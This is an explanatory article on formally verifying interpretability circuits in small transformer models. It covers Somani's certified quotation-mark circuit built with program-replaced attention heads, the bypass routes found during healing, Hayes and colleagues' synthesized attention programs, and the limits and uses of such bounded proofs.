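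Edge necessity considers only one deletion at a time, so a circuit can satisfy it and still contain superfluous parts. Hadad and colleagues give an example of a circuit with three parts that output $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, combined by XOR, which returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the circuit computes $x_2$. Deleting any single part breaks the circuit, but deleting both copies of $x_1$ leaves a smaller circuit that still computes $x_2$.

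Robustness is the only one of the four that covers infinitely many cases, and in a model without a final normalisation it has a simple formula. Let $u_t$ be the vector that the model multiplies with $r_E(x)$ to get token t's logit. If the circuit chooses y over t by a margin m, the largest safe change is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{m}{\lVert u_y - u_t \rVert_1}$$

where the denominator adds up the absolute differences between the two vectors. Suppose the margin is 2 and the vectors have 768 components that differ by 0.1 on average. The denominator is 76.8, so the decision survives any change below 0.026 in every component at once.

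### Two tasks with 128 inputs each

Somani began with the transformer of about 8,000 parameters and 32 tokens. It learned to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark, and between a square and a curly closing bracket. Each task has exactly 128 inputs. The quotation circuit had three edges and the bracket circuit six, and both passed all four checks with ε = 0.01. Running all 128 inputs would have settled equivalence, so the equivalence result mainly tests whether the extraction and the translation into logic were correct.

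The robustness proof was fragile. This model used BandNorm, a piecewise-linear substitute for layer normalisation, and the verifier could certify a decision only if the change η never crossed from one linear piece to another. In a second model trained in the same way, 64 of the 128 inputs in each task were so close to a crossing that the verifier returned "unknown", even at ε = 0.001, though it found no wrong decisions. A model without normalisation has no pieces to cross, and its proofs succeeded at every ε tested, up to 0.01.

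Somani next replaced the attention heads in the circuits with programs. A fixed rule about token identities and positions, such as "attend to the latest quotation mark", determines where a program head attends. Learned matrices still determine what the head reads there and what it writes to later layers. Installing a program disturbs the model, so Somani retrained it afterwards, a step called healing.

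Training then bypassed the programs. The loss rewards correct outputs however the model computes them, so other heads could take over the task. In one run the healed model was almost indistinguishable from the original, but its decisions no longer depended on the program. Somani then added a penalty that made each replaced head individually important, and the behaviour moved to another head later in the model. Getting circuits that use the programs and pass all four checks required a third objective, which tested the heads singly and together in both the circuit and the full model, and one more round of replacement.

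### The quotation-mark circuit at GPT-2's scale

The larger model has GPT-2's dimensions but differs in several ways meant to make proofs possible. Somani trained it with sparsemax instead of softmax and LeakyReLU instead of GPT-2's smoother activation, which raised the validation loss from 3.134 to 3.197. Somani then removed all 25 normalisation layers over a further 5,000 training steps, replacing each layer's varying scale with a constant that later matrices could absorb. This raised the loss only slightly, to 3.206.

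Healing again failed to reach exact agreement in two attempts of 10,000 steps each. A third version reached it, but the model made the same decisions with both program heads removed.

To find out whether healing had created this bypass, Somani removed the two original heads from the untouched model. It still chose the right mark on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts (98.1%). When the whole circuit selected at that stage was removed, it chose correctly on 710, compared with 640 expected from guessing. So the bypass already existed, and healing only extended it to the remaining 24 prompts.

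To solve this, Somani froze every parameter outside the program heads, recorded a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any of those parameters does), and trained only the program heads' reading and writing matrices. When the program heads are switched off, nothing that training changed can affect the output, so training can't have created a new bypass. This argument is deductive and doesn't rely on tests. The frozen model needed only a small correction because, before this training, the installed programs gave just 23 wrong decisions, all on prompts that the backup route didn't cover.

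After this calibration, the full model and the circuit were each right on all 1,280 prompts. One of the two program heads proved unnecessary, which left a circuit of three edges:

$$\text{embedding} \to \text{MLP 0} \to \text{program head 7.11} \to \text{logits}$$

MLP 0 is the first layer's block of neurons, and 7.11 is the head's index in the model. The circuit passed all four checks on the 1,280 prompts, half of which need a single mark and half of which need a double mark. The smallest certified radius was 0.01515, above the target of 0.01, and the median was 0.0226. The checks took 66.61 seconds in total.

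Deleting any single edge changed the decision on 640 prompts, presumably because the circuit is a chain. Cutting it anywhere stops the type of the opening mark from reaching the logits, so the circuit gives the same answer to every prompt and gets half of them wrong. The smallest radius is only a twentieth of the typical variation in a vector's components near this model's output, which is about 0.3. When the rest of the model is switched back on, it probably changes the final vector by far more than the certificate allows. The certificate therefore adds little evidence about the full model's decisions beyond the direct run on all 1,280 prompts.

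The preprint is unusually careful to state its limits. The proof applies to a modified and calibrated model and does not show that the original heads followed the programs. It covers a choice between two tokens on a fixed list of prompts. It holds in exact arithmetic, and the actual software matched the exact candidate logits to within about $10^{-8}$. A solver also found a counterexample outside the domain, in an older set of synthetic inputs of at most three tokens. When a domain contains only full-length prompts, failures can occur on shorter inputs as well as longer ones.

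### Why the exact bracket circuit kept every head

Somani didn't attempt the same proof for brackets, because the only circuit that was right on all 512 new prompts had 340 edges and used all 144 heads. Its 158 nodes were the 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks, the embedding and the logits, so the search had removed connections but no components.

Choosing a bracket takes the same steps as choosing a quotation mark, so Somani concludes that the trained model spreads one behaviour more widely than the other. When a behaviour is spread widely, a circuit that has to be right on every prompt must include many minor components. Suppose that on the hardest prompt the correct bracket leads by 0.05, and that 60 minor heads each contribute 0.001 to that margin. The circuit can leave out any one of them, but leaving out all 60 flips the decision. A circuit that only has to be right on 99% of prompts can leave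 out such heads.

However, 144 is not a lower bound, and a smaller exact circuit may exist. After two rounds in which sparse bracket circuits failed on new prompts, Somani changed the selection rule to rank circuits by worst-case margin first and size second. This rule favours large circuits, and the search wasn't designed to rule out smaller exact ones.

### Programs fitted to the heads of existing models

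A cheaper approach is to leave the model as it is and accept an approximate program. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, did this for every attention head in four existing models. They gave a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, examples of where a head attends in simple children's stories, and asked for a Python function that predicts the head's attention from the text alone. Each function went through one round of corrections. The 1,664 programs, one per head, cost about $150 in total.

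The measure of agreement is the overlap between the real attention weights A and the predicted weights Â:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,\hat A) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}$$

If a head puts 0.7 of its weight on one token and 0.3 on another, and the program puts all of its weight on the first, the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or 54%. Because the weights at each position sum to 1, an overlap of 70% means the program puts about 18% of the attention in the wrong place.

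| Model | Heads | Mean overlap (main text) | Mean overlap (appendix) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 69% | 61% |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 704 | 74% | 67% |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 672 | 79% | not given |

These figures use the best program in the library for each head, which was almost never the one written for that head. In TinyLlama, the programs written for particular heads had a mean overlap of only 28%. In the fourth model, BERT, tokens can also attend to later ones, and the programs fitted it worse than the other three.

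Hayes and colleagues also ran the models with programs in place of heads, starting with the best-fitting programs. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. Accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks didn't fall significantly until they had replaced 30% to 40% of the heads. Inserting programs of the wrong type raised perplexity more than tenfold within the first 5% to 10% of heads, so the choice of program matters.

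This is good evidence that simple rules describe where many heads attend, but weaker evidence about what the heads do, because the programs replace only the attention weights. The learned matrices still determine what a head reads and writes. Many of the heads that the programs fit best send nearly all their attention to the first token, and removing these heads does little harm. In TinyLlama, replacing heads with programs was no better than deleting them until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. Each benchmark score comes from 200 questions, so a drop of a few percentage points would be hard to detect.

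None of this is a proof, and the programs would be hard to use in one. They can call spaCy and NLTK, libraries for analysing English, and parts of those libraries are trained models that a solver would also have to encode. Somani's programs therefore use a much smaller language. They also had to pass a different test, exact agreement on decisions over the whole domain. In the small model, the programs that passed overlapped the original heads' choice of tokens by only 69% to 88%, so exact agreement doesn't require high overlap. High overlap doesn't guarantee exact agreement either, because the misplaced weight may change the decision on a single prompt.

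### From "proved on D" to "this is what the component does"

A reader who concludes from the result for head 7.11 that the head closes quotation marks by copying the opening one must assume four things beyond the theorem: that D contains the inputs that matter, that the choice between two tokens captures the behaviour, that the same mechanism operates outside D, and that the object covered by the proof is the one deployed.

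A generator produced the 1,280 prompts, and it could easily omit features of ordinary text, such as apostrophes, nested quotations, and quotation marks opened 500 tokens earlier. A real document would match one of the prompts exactly only by coincidence. The best reply to this objection is that some applications fix their inputs. If software only fills in known templates, the researcher can define D by those templates and prove the claim for the inputs that will occur. When D is defined by a rule, the researcher can also check logged inputs against it. If 3,000 independently sampled inputs all fall within D, the 3/n rule puts the share outside D below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This reply doesn't apply when a fixed list of prompts is meant to represent English in general.

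A model that closes quotations well also has to predict when to close them. The projected decision covers only which quotation mark the circuit ranks higher, and the circuit may rank "the" above both. A proof about which mark to use still seems worth having, since that is a separate question from when to close the quotation, as long as the interpretation is limited to "which". A stronger claim would be that the chosen mark also outranks all 50,256 other tokens. Checking this over 1,280 prompts takes about 64 million comparisons of known numbers, which a computer can do. But the stronger claim would probably be false of a three-edge circuit, because the evidence that a quotation has ended comes from other parts of the model.

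The premise about inputs outside D has the most direct evidence against it. Sparse circuits in this model were exact on hundreds of prompts and then wrong on new ones, and a second route already handles 98.1% of the quotation prompts. Longer inputs also introduce dilution and untested positions. For an unmodified model, a researcher can at least measure whether the mechanism stays the same. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) defines circuit stability as a model's ability to apply a consistent circuit across different inputs, and relates it to generalization in three case studies. A high stability score would make the premise more plausible, but any measurement on samples can miss an exception.

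The modified model allows a much better reply. Its program head applies its rule to every input, inside D or outside it, because the rule is part of the code. Only the learned parts need extrapolation, and in this circuit they are simple. MLP 0 processes each position separately, and the circuit omits the attention layer that would mix positions before it. If the program always selects a single opening mark, the circuit's decision depends only on that mark's token and position. Four opening-mark tokens and a window of 1,024 positions give 4,096 cases. Checking them all would take less than three minutes at the speed of the existing check and would cover every input that fits in the window.

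Such a proof would also have to show that the program selects the right mark in every sequence. This is a claim about two short programs, and it suits the inductive methods that work for C-RASP. Somani doesn't attempt this, and the counterexample on a short input suggests that the claim would need to be restricted. The proof would still apply only to the circuit, because the other heads in the full model respond to the rest of the text.

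The proof covers a modified model that nobody deploys, and its perplexity of 25.6 is about 11% higher than that of the ordinary model trained for comparison. One option is to deploy the modified model where the guarantee is worth the higher perplexity, and to use the recorded hashes to confirm that its weights are the ones covered by the proof. Rounding is a smaller worry, since the certified radius allows for errors of up to 0.015 in each component of the final vector. The modified and original models may also work in the same way. Sun and Toneva's comparison of interpretations could test this, but it gives statistical evidence, so the proof wouldn't carry over to the original model. Somani also points out that the proof never encodes the frozen remainder of the model, so program heads might work in an ordinary softmax model. If they do, the premise that the proof covers the model in use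 would be much easier to defend, but the experiment has yet to be done.

### Uses that stay inside the domain

Refuting an interpretation needs none of these premises. A single counterexample in D refutes the claim about D and every wider claim that includes it. Somani gives an example from a separate experiment on tracking quotation marks, which used a surrogate for the original circuit. A proposed program agreed with all the examples used to select it. A solver then found the three-token input `!`, `"`, `!`, on which the program chooses a double quotation mark but both the surrogate and the original circuit choose a single one. The refutation therefore applies to the circuit as well as the surrogate. The refutation excludes only programs built from the same template, so a different kind of program might still fit.

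A bounded proof can also serve as a regression test, a check that developers repeat after every change to make sure nothing has broken. Updating the weights invalidates the old proof, but the domain, the program and the checker can be reused, and repeating the quotation checks takes about a minute. These checks can reveal more than which answers are right or wrong. If the smallest radius fell from 0.015 to 0.002 after an update, every decision would still be right, but some would be much closer to changing. Running the model with the program heads switched off would show whether the behaviour had moved elsewhere in the model. In the healing experiments it did move, but the answers stayed correct, so an ordinary test suite would have missed the move.

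Finally, software can enforce the domain while the system runs. It checks whether each input belongs to D, passes it to the model if it does, and otherwise refuses or uses a fallback. The forum essay *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability* has a similar goal, and proposes proofs that a model produces no harmful token for any input in a formally specified domain. Enforcement would be pointless for 1,280 fixed prompts, because a table of 1,280 answers could replace the network. It is useful when D is too large to tabulate but membership is easy to check, as with the regions around known images that Hadad and colleagues use, where the software only has to measure a distance.

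The essay also suggests proving that a circuit can't bypass a guard layer unless a specific feature is active. Software could then monitor the feature instead of the input, so the proof could cover a much larger domain. The proof would have to exclude every other route through the model, and such routes are easy to miss. In the quotation experiments, the backup route went unnoticed even though it existed before Somani changed any heads.
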